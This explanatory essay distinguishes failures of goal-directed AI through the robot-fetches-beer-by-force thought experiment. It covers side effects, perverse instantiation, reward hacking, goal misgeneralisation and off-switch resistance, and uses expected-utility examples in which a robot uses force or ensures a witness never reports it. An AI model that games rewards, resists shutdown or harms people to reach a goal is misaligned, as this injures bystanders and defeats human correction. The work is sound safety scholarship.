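# The robot that fetches beer by violence: perverse instantiation and side effects in goal-directed AI

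## The beer errand and the stories it comes from

The beer errand is a thought experiment about artificial intelligence (AI). Someone tells a household robot, "Get me a beer." The fridge is empty, but there is a shop down the road and a neighbour has beer at home. The robot takes a bottle from the neighbour by force, because that is quicker and surer than going to the shop. It hurts the neighbour in the process, then brings the beer to its owner.

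In this report, an errand example is a thought experiment in which an everyday task, such as fetching a drink, leads a capable agent to do harm. People who work on AI safety tell such stories to argue that a capable machine can do exactly what someone asked in a way that nobody wanted. The beer version seems to have no single inventor. Similar stories have appeared in print with coffee or milk as the drink, and there are much older ones in myth. The task itself is ordinary, and in 2010 the robotics company Willow Garage got its PR2, a wheeled robot with two arms, to fetch beer from a fridge.

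In this field, an agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about an outcome. The beer robot is an agent because it chooses between getting beer from the shop and getting it from the neighbour. Many useful machines are not agents. Conn (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem*, gives the example of the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner. Its designers know that the customer wants a clean floor, but the machine only runs a procedure that they expect to work most of the time. If the kitten has left a mess on the carpet, the Roomba will smear it around the living room. The Roomba does harm during a household task, as the beer robot does, but it does not choose that harm as a means to a goal.

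The agent's objective is what people have built, trained or told it to bring about. For the beer robot it is something like "the owner has a beer, as soon and as surely as possible". The intended goal is what the person giving the order wanted, including everything left unsaid: a beer from the fridge or the shop, paid for, with nobody hurt, and no beer at all if getting one turned out to be too much trouble. The objective also differs from the spoken order, because the owner never mentioned speed or certainty, which were already built into the robot.

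### What the order leaves out

The instruction "Get me a beer" doesn't specify whose beer to get, what it may cost, how long the robot may take, or what it may do to people in the way. An owner who noticed one of these gaps could add a rule, but "Get me a beer, and don't hit anyone" would still allow burglary, threats, or lying about a gas leak to get the neighbour out of the house.

In *Semantic Vector Spaces for Broadening Consideration of Consequences*, Summers Stay (2018) argues that no order in ordinary language could close every loophole. Speakers rely on background knowledge they share with the listener. Some of it is innate, such as the need for food and for safety from harm, and people learn the rest over a lifetime, including property rights and social conventions. The beer robot violates both parts. Summers Stay gives the example of a boy who hits a baseball through a window and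 whose mother tells him not to do that again. She might mean that he should never hit a ball with a bat, never play near the house, or never move his arms. The boy works out what she means because he would be angry if someone broke his things, a shortcut that a robot lacks unless its makers supply one.

Writing the instructions with more time and care would help less than one might hope. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020), Dorsa Sadigh, who studies human-robot interaction at Stanford, discusses self-driving cars. People in the street will say they want such a car to avoid collisions. But a car that puts safety above everything drives too slowly and brakes so often that its passengers feel sick. Sadigh had often sat in San Francisco traffic behind a self-driving car that had stopped dead for something like a plastic bag in the wind.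 The car was following its programmers' instructions. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, concludes more generally in the same article that nobody can list and correctly weigh every goal, exception and caveat in advance. Stalled cars do not prove that, but the beer story needs only the weaker claim that the person on the sofa has not listed and weighed them all.

People send each other out for beer in the same words every day, and no one gets hurt. The instruction is just as incomplete when a flatmate hears it, so the missing detail cannot fully explain the robot's violence. The robot must also either lack the background knowledge that people share or have it and not act on it.

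### Wishes, bottles and paperclips

The oldest of these stories are about magic. Summers Stay dates the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice to the second century AD and groups it with the stories of King Midas, the genies of the *Arabian Nights*, the golems of Jewish legend and Tithonus, to whom Zeus granted immortality without eternal youth. In each story, a magical power fulfills a request literally and leaves the person who made it worse off. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and this included his food, drink and family.

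Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), carried these tales over to automation. Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, observed that in many of them the agencies of magic are "literal-minded". His best specimen is "The Monkey's Paw", a story by W. W. Jacobs in which a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works calls to tell him that the machinery has killed the young man, and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. This is closer to the beer errand than Midas is. Midas's wish was bad in itself, whereas there is nothing wrong with £200, or with a beer, except how it arrived. (Wiener also lists the genie and the fisherman, which hardly fits. As he tells it, the genie has simply vowed to kill the man who lets him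 out, and nobody misreads a wish.)

Wiener also gave more mundane cases. If someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity, the owner may go bankrupt with a mountain of unsalable bottles before finding out that production should have stopped six months earlier. If someone trains a machine for war on a war game whose rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. From these cases he drew the warning that later writers quote most. When people use a machine that they cannot efficiently interfere with, they had better make certain beforehand that its goal is "the purpose which we really desire". He thought they could not interfere because the machine would work so fast that it would finish before anyone had the information to stop it.

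People still make this comparison. *AI Alignment*, a page from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, likens today's more autonomous AI systems to wish-granting genies that work from incomplete instructions.

The best-known modern story of this kind is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maker. In most retellings, somebody gives a machine a harmless-looking job and it overdoes it; Quanta Magazine's version has a superintelligent robot with the "seemingly innocuous" goal of making paper clips. In Bostrom's original 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, nobody asks for paperclips. The paper first mentions them to show that an artificial mind need not have anything like human motives. Such a mind's only goal could be something "completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as possible, and it would resist any attempt to change that goal. A few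 pages later, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system of a superintelligence (a mind that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field), and it turns first the earth and then growing parts of space into paperclip factories. The paper draws the old moral that people should be careful what they wish for from such a machine, because they might get it. Bostrom later named the literal-minded genie's trick perverse instantiation, which means satisfying a goal in a way that violates the intentions of those who set it.

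In that paper, Bostrom also suggests the obvious reply, that a superintelligence could help people work out the real intention behind their request, which would make clumsy wording less dangerous.

### Coffee, cats and milk

Around 2015 the stories moved from factories and planets to cars and kitchens. In *Rise of Concerns about AI*, Dietterich and Horvitz (2015) asked whether a self-driving car told to get to the airport "as quickly as possible" would drive at 125 miles an hour and endanger everyone else on the road. Thomas Dietterich was president of the main professional association for AI research, and Eric Horvitz ran a Microsoft research laboratory. They called this a "Sorcerer's Apprentice" risk, one of five kinds of near-term problem they wanted computer scientists to work on, and noted that similar scenarios had already appeared in the press. They were not trying to spread alarm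 about superintelligence, but they thought many of the dystopian tales about it were variations on the same theme. To address the problem, they argued, an AI system must reason about what people intend and recognize when to stop and ask.

Russell's coffee robot appeared in print in June 2016, in *Should We Fear Supersmart Robots?*, a Scientific American essay that dismisses Hollywood's spontaneously evil machines as "just silly". Russell writes that a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, because it can't fetch coffee once switched off, or even to exterminate anyone who might interfere. He quotes Wiener's warning in the same essay but replaces Wiener's reason with an ellipsis. The omission suits Russell's story, because Wiener feared that people would be too slow to stop the machine, whereas Russell's robot acts first because they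 may be quick enough.

The version that most people know is milder and funnier. In his TED talk *3 principles for creating safer AI*, Russell (2017) told the audience that if they remembered one thing, it should be that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". He then showed a picture of his laboratory's PR2, the model of robot that had fetched the beer seven years before, with a big red off switch on its back. He described it reasoning that it should disable the switch and probably taser the other people in Starbucks. The tasers also appear in the slides for his later lecture, *How Not to Destroy the World with Artificial Intelligence*. Of all the printed versions, this is the closest to the beer errand, since the robot attacks bystanders to get one drink. It attacks them because they might get in its way, however, whereas the beer robot attacks the neighbour because the neighbour has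 the beer.

The joke soon had a sequel in Ernest Davis's comic poem *The Parable of the Robot and the Milk*, which cites Russell by name. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University, imagines a robot sent five blocks for a quart of milk. To be certain of getting there and back, it first launches a cyberattack that freezes every moving device within five hundred miles. When its owner reaches for the off switch, it breaks his neck, apologises, and quickly brings the milk home. The poem reads more like mockery of the argument than support for it, because it is hard to believe that a machine able to stop all the traffic in several states would go to such trouble over one quart of milk.

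Russell's other domestic robot cooks the cat. In the TED version, the owner is late from work, the children are hungry and the fridge is empty. The robot sees the cat and has not learned that its sentimental value outweighs its nutritional value. Russell tells the story partly as good news, because a single headline about a cooked cat would end the domestic robot industry, so manufacturers have a strong reason to solve the problem long before anyone builds a superintelligent machine. This is a fair point, and it also applies to the beer robot, since a machine that beat up the neighbours would not stay on sale for long.

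In another scene from the same talk, the harm falls on a stranger far from the house. A digital assistant reminds its user of a twentieth-anniversary dinner that clashes with a meeting with the secretary-general. It then tells the user not to worry, because it has arranged to delay the secretary-general's plane.

Writers seem to have moved from planet-scale scenarios to everyday errands mostly because an errand is an innocent order. When a machine built to wage war or make money causes a disaster, readers can blame the desire for conquest or too much money, but they can't blame anyone for wanting a cup of coffee.

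The wording changed along with the scale. Wiener's factory runs at maximum productivity, Bostrom's machine makes as many paperclips as possible, and the passenger wants to reach the airport as quickly as possible. Cornell University's *Be Careful What You Tell Your Robot to Do, Expert Warns* (2017) reports a lecture in which the computer scientist Daniel Weld gave another example. A household robot told to clean up as much dirt as possible may start making messes so that it has more to clean. All these orders contain a superlative, and a sensible reader will object that nobody should give a powerful machine an order like that. "Fetch the coffee" has no superlative, and the job is done once the robot has brought one cup.

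But something has to cause the violence, so the storyteller puts the superlative in the robot instead of the order. The coffee robot must make as sure as it can of getting the coffee, and the beer robot takes the quickest and surest route to a beer. A robot that accepted any reasonable route would have gone to the shop. The small errand makes the order innocent, but the story then depends on an assumption about how the machine chooses, which the storyteller seldom states.

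Another robot sent to fetch a drink shows how much depends on that assumption. In *Officer, arrest that robot!*, Kaplan (2015) imagines a home robot going to Starbucks to buy its owner a Frappuccino. The robot learns how to behave by watching people, and it has recently seen a passer-by hold down a purse snatcher while a crowd looked on with approval. On its way, it sees a man grapple with a woman and take her purse, so it wrestles him to the ground and calls the police. The man and woman are married and were squabbling over the car keys. Kaplan uses the story to ask who is legally responsible, and his fictional judge has the robot's memory erased and gives the injured man the robot for a year. The violence does nothing to get the Frappuccino and, if anything, delays the robot. Kaplan's robot mistook a quarrel for a robbery, and with better information it would have walked on. The beer robot,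 however, already knows where the beer is, how far away the shop is and what it will take to get the bottle out of the neighbour's hands, so better information would not have saved the neighbour.

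## Perverse instantiation, side effects and three other failures told apart

Better information could fix Kaplan's robot, but the beer robot needs a different objective. AI safety researchers have named many such failures, and popular examples of robots running errands mix at least five of them: negative side effects, perverse instantiation, specification gaming, goal misgeneralisation and harmful instrumental goals. Each one fits a slightly different version of the beer robot example.

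### The vase and the guest

A negative side effect is harm that an agent does, while pursuing its goal, to something its objective does not mention. In this version of the errand, the fridge is full and the robot brings its owner the beer, but on the way it knocks down a guest standing between it and the kitchen.

The standard example, with a vase in place of the guest, comes from Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016). *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes a robot that must move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for that, but the robot could also short-circuit sockets or damage walls, and nobody can list every such harm. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment implicitly assigns no value to the rest, so the agent may cause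 major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" at its task. According to Amodei and colleagues, the designer should have written something closer to "perform task X subject to common-sense constraints on the environment".

Their paper made side effects a standard category in AI safety, though they credit earlier, informal discussion of "low impact agents" with a version of the idea. They expect side effects to be bad on average because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it. A side effect that everyone likes doesn't need to be prevented. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), a set of small test environments for learning agents, gives a longer list of people's unstated expectations for a box-moving robot. It should not break a vase, scratch the furniture or bump into humans.

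### Make us smile

In chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom applies the term perverse instantiation to a superintelligence that satisfies the criteria of its final goal (the thing it seeks for its own sake) in a way that "violates the intentions of the programmers who defined the goal". A robot with the objective "the owner has a beer" could fail in the same way by putting a bottle in the owner's hand and then preventing anyone from opening it, because an owner who has drunk the beer no longer has one. This satisfies the objective as written, but the owner wanted to drink the beer.

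Bostrom's own illustration starts with the goal "Make us smile". In the passage that *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) quotes from Bostrom's book, the machine paralyses people's facial muscles so that they smile constantly. When the programmers forbid direct interference with facial muscles, it stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. The programmers then ask instead for what a smile is supposed to indicate, with the goal "Make us happy", and the machine implants electrodes in the pleasure centres of people's brains. Bostrom adds that it might do better still by copying their minds into computers and playing each copy a minute of bliss on a loop. If the programmers conclude that the machine lacks a conscience and tell it to avoid the pangs of a bad one, it removes whatever part of itself produces guilt.

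John Danaher, in a summary of the chapter for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, blames the programmers' mental filters. People who hear "make us smile" think of jokes, because habit and instinct keep other methods from occurring to them. A machine without those filters may rate jokes as a laborious way to produce smiles. Bostrom also assumes that the machine chooses whichever method achieves the goal most fully, and a paralysed face smiles more reliably than an amused one. A new wording therefore has to make the intended method score higher than every alternative, including those no programmer has imagined.

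A badly worded goal can also work well for a long time. In an excerpt from the book, published as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, a machine's goal is to make its project's sponsor happy. At first it can only do this by giving helpful answers, being charming and making money, and it pleases the sponsor more as it grows more capable. Eventually it becomes clever enough to produce the happiness directly, with electrodes in the sponsor's brain. The wording was flawed from the start, but the machine had fewer options then.

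Agar complains that in this sequence Bostrom plays the superintelligence himself and finds a way round every attempt to make it friendly. A handful of failed wordings, all chosen by the person who defeats them, cannot show that every wording will fail. But Bostrom calls the examples illustrations, and argues only that failing to find a perverse reading is poor evidence that none exists.

### The empty bottle

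In specification gaming, also called reward hacking, an agent scores well on the stated measure of success without doing the task. Suppose the beer robot earns its reward when a sensor detects a beer bottle in the owner's hand. The robot can earn that reward by handing over an empty bottle from the recycling box, which is nearer than the fridge.

Amodei and colleagues describe a cleaning robot that earns reward for seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes. In another of their examples, a designer notices that a robot uses more bleach when it cleans well, and rewards it for the amount it uses. The robot can then earn reward by pouring bleach down the drain. This illustrates Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The failure is common outside thought experiments. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian,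 McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) found it in every language model tested.

The empty bottle and the bottle that nobody may open are different failures, though they look alike because each robot satisfies some criterion to the letter. The owner with the unopened bottle does have a beer, and the people with paralysed faces are smiling, at least by the machine's criterion. The owner with the empty bottle has no beer, even though the sensor reading is right.

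Writers do not keep to this boundary. Bostrom's list of perverse instantiations includes a machine that seizes its own reward signal and holds it at the maximum, which Amodei and colleagues count as reward hacking. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) defines specification gaming as optimising an explicit metric while violating the spirit of the task, which would also cover the paralysed faces. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) uses a still wider category, which combines specification gaming with cases where an agent follows the letter of a request but breaks unstated safety rules or ethical norms. That category would include the beer robot's attack on the neighbour. The narrow sense is more useful for the errand examples because it separates robots that brought a beer from robots that did not.

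### The bottle of bleach

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent receives correct training signals but learns a goal that leads it to act differently from what was intended in new situations. Suppose the robot's makers train it in a kitchen where every brown bottle holds beer. They reward it only for bringing beer, and it learns to bring brown bottles. In its new home, it finds a brown bottle of bleach under the sink and brings it to the owner.

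The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a real example from a video game. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a more elaborate experiment in a simulated 3D world. The agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order that it did not know. During training an expert bot visited them in the right order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with a bot that always took a wrong order. The agent followed that bot past the obstacles just as skilfully and collected one penalty after another, although it could observe the penalties. It would usually have scored better by moving at random. In a separate test the researchers turned the agent's view upside down, and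 it got stuck near the top of the map. They count following the wrong bot as goal misgeneralisation, but not getting stuck, because the stuck agent was no longer competent.

Under their definition, an agent in the new situation must have the capabilities that the intended goal requires, but its behaviour must fit some other goal and not the intended one. The agent need not desire the other goal or represent it internally. They provisionally count an agent as capable of a task if a little extra tuning would make it perform the task well. The bleach robot therefore meets the definition only if it could quickly learn to tell the bottles apart, for instance because it can already read labels. If its camera cannot distinguish beer from bleach at all, the robot has a capability problem.

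Correcting the measure of success would not help the bleach robot, because the measure was already correct. More varied training might help, perhaps even one practice session with bleach under the sink. Shah and colleagues trained agents to collect apples in a small grid world while monsters chased them and shields offered protection. The rewards were the same for all the agents, but some trained only in 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present. In a 200-step test, these agents kept gathering shields at the expense of apples after most of the monsters had gone. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had seen the world without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained for the full 200 steps.

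### The hand on the off switch

An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues only because it helps achieve another goal. Most are harmless, such as opening the fridge door. But if the owner reaches for the off switch, the robot disables the owner because, like Russell's coffee robot, it can't complete its task once it is switched off. On the Oxford Martin School's page *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom says that most goals a superintelligent agent might have are not evil in themselves but would entail sub-goals incompatible with human survival. An agent that wanted as many paperclips as possible might eliminate people so that they could not switch it off.

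The robot may injure the guest and the owner equally, but knocking the guest down doesn't help it fetch the beer. If the guest had stepped aside, the robot would have gone past. But it needs to stop the owner from pressing the switch, so if the owner ran to a second switch in the next room, the robot would have a reason to follow. A harmful instrumental goal is therefore more dangerous than indifference, because the victim can't escape it by getting out of the way.

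### Which of these is the beer robot?

In the original story, the owner gets exactly the beer they asked for, and only the robot's methods are wrong. This rules out specification gaming, because the robot did the task.

Goal misgeneralisation is possible, but the story does not give enough of the robot's history to decide. Suppose its makers trained it in houses where the fridge was always full, and rewarded it correctly every time. A robot that had learned to fetch beer by the quickest sure route would have behaved just like one that had learned to fetch it without hurting anyone. The difference would appear only when the fridge was empty. The attack on the neighbour would then be goal misgeneralisation. It could also be a side effect or a perverse instantiation, because those labels describe what the robot did in pursuit of its goal, while goal misgeneralisation describes how it came by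 that goal.

The beer case fits the wording of Bostrom's definition of perverse instantiation, because the robot satisfies its goal in a way that violates its owner's intentions, which included leaving the neighbour alone. Danaher reads the concept this broadly, treating infrastructure profusion, another of Bostrom's categories, as a specific form of it. In infrastructure profusion, an agent turns vast resources into equipment for a modest goal, such as converting the solar system into computer hardware to settle one question in mathematics. People wanted the answer, and all the harm comes from how the machine gets it. The same is true of robbing the neighbour for a beer, so if infrastructure profusion is a form of perverse instantiation, the robbery is a perverse instantiation too.

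Bostrom distinguishes perverse instantiation from infrastructure profusion. In his mathematical example, the answer is the intended outcome and harmless in itself, and the harm comes from the hardware. In a single paperclip disaster, he classes the surplus paperclips as perverse instantiation and the factories that made them as infrastructure profusion. On that division, the attack on the neighbour belongs with the factories, because the beer story still ends with someone on a sofa with a beer. In "make us smile", the end state itself is wrong, since people are left with their faces frozen.

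The definition may also be too loose to settle the question. Wolf-Brenner argues in *Make Us Smile! AI and the Violation of Human Intentions* that "intention" is the weak point. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of Move 37, which it estimated a human would play once in 10,000 times. Its programmers intended it to win, but they can hardly have intended a move that surprised them. If every unintended route to a goal is perverse, then Move 37 is perverse, along with most of what makes such programs worth building. Wolf-Brenner suggests that people may be confusing "unintended" with "unanticipated".

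On this view, a plan violates someone's intentions if that person would have rejected it had they seen it in advance. Nobody anticipated Move 37, but AlphaGo's programmers would gladly have approved it, whereas the beer robot's owner would have forbidden the equally unanticipated attack on the neighbour. Wolf-Brenner tests this with a case in which a customer asks for a sandwich and gets ham and cheese from a cook who doesn't know the customer is a vegetarian. The customer would have rejected the ham, so the sandwich violates the customer's intentions. Wolf-Brenner is right that the cook is not to blame, but blame is a separate question. The test still doesn't settle whether the beer robot's failure is perverse instantiation or a side effect, since the owner would also have forbidden knocking down the guest.

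The beer case fits one definition of "side effect" better than another. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems* (2020) defines negative side effects as undesired effects that occur in addition to the ones the agent intends. The robot's use of force does not fit this definition, because the robot intends to overpower the neighbour to get the bottle. But Amodei and colleagues define side effects by what the objective leaves out, and the robot's objective leaves out the neighbour entirely. The injuries don't help the robot, which would have done just as well if the neighbour had let go at once. On balance, the beer case is a negative side effect in the sense of Amodei and colleagues, though the use of force is also a harmful instrumental goal. Calling the case a perverse instantiation stretches Bostrom's term beyond his own examples.

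Labelling the failure correctly helps identify the repair. In "make us smile", each new wording is an attempt to describe the desired end more accurately. In the beer case, that description was already good enough, and a better definition of "beer" or "owner" would not protect the neighbour. The objective has to take account of things other than the beer.

A commenter in *Superintelligence 12*, an online reading group's discussion of Bostrom's chapter, proposed telling the machine to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. The commenter thought that this wording had no perverse reading, and that a machine unable to understand the second half would not understand "make 10 paperclips" either. The same clause would protect the neighbour, if the robot understood it and acted on it. Its effect on the goal "make us smile" is less clear.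 That goal permits the machine to change people's faces, and paralysing them might count as a smaller disturbance than supplying enough comedy and good news to keep everyone smiling naturally. A sensible reading of "disturbing the world" would forbid the paralysis because people need their faces for eating and talking, but the machine would still have the wrong idea of a smile.

Adding a constraint can be seen as rewording the goal, since "the owner has a beer and nobody gets hurt" is itself a goal. Amodei and colleagues put side effects and reward hacking under the same heading, a wrong objective function, but they also point out that side effects are similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so one general remedy, such as a penalty for disturbing things, might work for thousands of errands. Wrong ideas of "smile", "happy" and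 "clean" have little in common, so a general remedy for them is unlikely.

### Harm that the robot saw coming

*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) describes side effects as things that an AI does "by accident or indifference", which are two different faults. A robot might knock over a guest by accident because it didn't notice them, or out of indifference because it predicted the fall but kept going, since its objective gave no weight to falls.

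The 2020 paper on incomplete knowledge is mainly about accidents. It argues that an agent can cause side effects even when its objective matches the user's goals, because its model of the world is incomplete. One of its examples is a real-life version of Conn's kitten story, involving a robot vacuum cleaner in a Florida house. Amodei and colleagues are concerned with indifference. They class side effects among the failures that would remain "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". The term "side effect" therefore covers both harms that better knowledge would prevent and harms that it would not. An engineer could tell them apart by warning the robot that there is a guest in the hallway. If the robot can steer round the guest but still walks straight ahead, the harm was not caused by a lack of knowledge.

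The beer robot is indifferent, because it knows that it will hurt the neighbour and goes ahead anyway. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* cites similar behaviour in real systems. In 2025 tests by Li and colleagues, advanced models recognised that they were breaking a constraint and still broke it.

An agent can also give some weight to a harm and still cause it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) distinguishes two ways this could happen when the harm is that people lose power over their own future. The agent may count the harm as much less bad than it should, or it may value its own goal so highly that the goal outweighs the harm. A robot that bruises a neighbour while fetching beer could have either fault. It may count hurting people as bad, but less bad than a ten-minute walk to the shop, or it may count it as quite bad but value a beer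 above almost everything. In either case, telling the robot that violence is bad would add nothing, because it already counts violence as bad.

The table sets the five versions of the errand beside the original.

| Failure | What the beer robot does | Does the owner get the beer? | What needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effect | Knocks down a guest on its way to the fridge | Yes | What the objective leaves out or, if the robot never noticed the guest, its knowledge |
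| Perverse instantiation | Hands over a beer and lets nobody open it | Yes, but cannot drink it | The description of the goal |
| Specification gaming | Hands over an empty bottle that its sensor counts as beer | No | The measure of success |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Brings bleach, because every brown bottle in training held beer | No | The range of training situations |
| Harmful instrumental goal | Disables the owner, who is reaching for the off switch | Yes, by force | The robot's reason to resist |
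| The original errand: a side effect, with force as the means | Takes the neighbour's beer by force | Yes | What the objective leaves out |

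## Why a maximising agent would choose the violent plan

The beer robot's objective gives no weight to the neighbour, but a robot with that objective could still walk to the shop without hurting anyone. Whether it picks the violent plan also depends on its rule for choosing between plans, which in this literature is usually to maximise expected utility.

### Expected utility

Utility is a number for how good an outcome is by the standard of the agent's objective. An agent rarely knows for certain how a plan will turn out. It therefore takes each possible outcome, multiplies its utility by the probability that the plan leads to it, and adds up the results. The total is the plan's expected utility (EU):

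EU(plan) = Σ P(outcome | plan) × U(outcome)

A maximising agent carries out whichever plan has the highest total score. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a very capable agent this way in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They call an objective consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. A neighbour's broken arm is also an outcome, but the objective counts it only if someone has included it.

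Suppose that the beer robot's utility is 1 if the beer arrives within ten minutes and 0 otherwise. Going to the shop works with probability 0.95, because there is sometimes a queue, and taking the neighbour's bottle by force works with probability 0.98. (All the numbers in the robot's calculations here are invented.)

EU(shop) = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0 = 0.95

EU(force) = 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 0 = 0.98

Force scores 0.03 higher than shopping, so a maximising agent chooses it. The neighbour's injury appears in neither line, which gives it a weight of zero. In a hundred such errands, force would deliver three more beers than shopping and injure a hundred neighbours.

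The robot chooses violence only because that plan has a 0.98 chance of getting the beer, while buying it from the shop has a 0.95 chance. If the shop opened a second till and the chance of success there rose to 0.99, the robot would buy the beer instead, though it would care no more about the neighbour than before. Most people would treat 0.95 and 0.98 as nearly equal and choose on other grounds, such as not wanting to hit anyone. A maximiser compares only the chances of success, so it picks the higher one however small the difference.

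### The price of an injury

Penalising harm, the obvious fix, works only if the penalty is large enough. If the robot loses λ units of utility whenever it hurts someone, and force always hurts the neighbour, then EU(force) falls to 0.98 − λ. The robot still chooses force if λ is below 0.03. With λ = 0.02, it treats the injury as bad but accepts it to raise its chance of getting a beer by three percentage points.

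The threshold also depends on the circumstances. If the shop is about to close and shopping works only 40% of the time, the robot chooses force for any λ below 0.58. A robot with λ = 0.5 would therefore buy the beer on ordinary evenings but rob the neighbour when the shop was likely to be shut. Force has no advantage in any circumstances once λ reaches 0.98, because it can never gain the robot more than that.

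A designer could easily set λ at 1, or at 1,000, and several AI researchers think that this solves the problem. They debated it publicly in 2019, in an exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, said the dangerous behaviours were "easily avoidable by simple terms in the objective". He said that cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody is stupid enough to build them. Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, thought it would be odd to give a machine the ability to kill people without also giving it priorities that ranked a life above a coffee.

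For the beer errand as described, they are right about the arithmetic. But λ covers only injuries, and every other kind of harm needs its own term. Soares illustrates this in *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* with the enchanted broom of the sorcerer's apprentice. The broom's utility is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. The human's utility function includes those values too, but also −10 if the workshop floods, +0.2 if the result is funny, −1,000,000 if someone gets killed, and "a whole lot more". LeCun answered that people can add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turns up. That works if the first instance is survivable and the machine accepts the correction.

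### The chance of getting caught

So far the robot has ignored everything that happens after it delivers the beer. Tony Zador, a neuroscientist who had just written an article with LeCun against fears of an AI takeover, objected in the same exchange that violence is risky for the machine because people retaliate. If the robot robs the neighbour, the police may impound it for a year, and it could not fetch anything during that time.

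We can include this by giving the robot ten later errands, each of which it will do peacefully with a 0.95 chance of success. Together they are worth 9.5. If it goes to the shop tonight, it keeps them all, and the total is 0.95 + 9.5 = 10.45. If it uses force, there is a chance s that someone seizes it and it loses all ten, so the total is 0.98 + 9.5(1 − s).

| Chance of seizure after the robbery (s) | Value of force | Value of shopping | The robot's choice |
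|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.48 | 10.45 | Force |
| 0.1% | 10.47 | 10.45 | Force |
| 1% | 10.39 | 10.45 | Shop |
| 10% | 9.53 | 10.45 | Shop |

The two plans tie when 9.5s = 0.03, so the robot would choose force only if s, the chance of trouble after a robbery, is below about 0.3%, or one in 317. In any ordinary street the chance is far higher, so the robot goes to the shop. Zador's objection removes most of the plausibility from the usual version of the story, because a robot that expects to be useful for years has a lot to lose by using force to get one beer.

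The calculation still gives the neighbour no weight. The robot is peaceful because of s, which depends on witnesses, police and the robot's strength. LeCun observed that human societies work partly in this way, since laws make people adopt "don't steal" as an instrumental goal to avoid punishment. The restraint lasts only while the agent can be caught and has a future to protect. A robot that is due to be scrapped in the morning has no later errands, so the comparison is again 0.98 against 0.95.

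An agent that would lose future reward if it were seized also has a reason to make seizure less likely. If plain robbery carries a 5% chance of seizure, it is worth about 10.01, well below shopping. The robot could also take the bottle and make sure that the neighbour never reports it. This takes longer, so the chance of delivering the beer on time drops to 0.97, but the chance of seizure falls to 0.1%. The plan is worth 0.97 + 9.49 = 10.46, slightly more than shopping. The threat of seizure has therefore made plain robbery a poor choice, but the best plan is now one that does the neighbour more harm. A large enough positive λ would help here, because it would penalise hurting the neighbour whether or not anyone found out.

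### Why a small errand does not mean a small effort

A modest goal may seem to protect people. The robot's goal is one beer, and its utility can never exceed 1, so it has no use for a brewery. It can finish its task, unlike Bostrom's paperclip maker, which always has more paperclips to make.

But the robot maximises expected utility, which stays below 1 while anything can still go wrong. In Soares's example of the broom, a 99.99% chance of a full cauldron has a higher expected utility than a 99.9% chance. The broom's utility function doesn't penalise effort, so any extra effort that raises that chance is worthwhile.

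The same reasoning applies after the beer robot has apparently succeeded. It hands over the bottle after six minutes and puts the probability of success at 0.999, because its camera may have misread the label on an alcohol-free beer, or the owner may be about to drop the bottle. With four minutes left, the robot can raise the probability to 0.9999 by taking a second bottle from another neighbour. Someone who simply wanted a beer would stop at the first bottle, but the robot takes the second because even a tiny gain counts and nothing in its objective weighs against taking the bottle.

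LeCun's first reply to the coffee argument was that the robot's self-preservation instinct disappears once it has brought the coffee, and its owner can then turn it off. He is right about a robot that is certain it has succeeded and, in practice, about one with a deadline. If the robot has ten minutes to bring a beer, nothing it does afterwards can change whether the beer came in time, so no further plan scores better than standing still. The deadline limits how long the robot keeps going, but not how hard it tries before then. Without a deadline, the robot may always have something to gain from checking the label again, fetching a spare or guarding the bottle.

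This shows that a small goal can justify unlimited effort. But the best plan need not be enormous, because big plans carry their own risks. If the robot robs a second neighbour, someone might come to the door and take the first bottle back. The cyberattack in Davis's milk poem raises the chance of getting the milk only if it doesn't also shut the shop. A robot that took these risks into account might well decide that the safest way to succeed was to put the bottle down gently and leave. However, its restraint would depend on that calculation rather than on the small size of the order. Soares suggests designing for a "task" in a stricter sense, a goal limited in time, space and effort, so that the limit is part of the objective itself.

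### The coffee robot and its off switch

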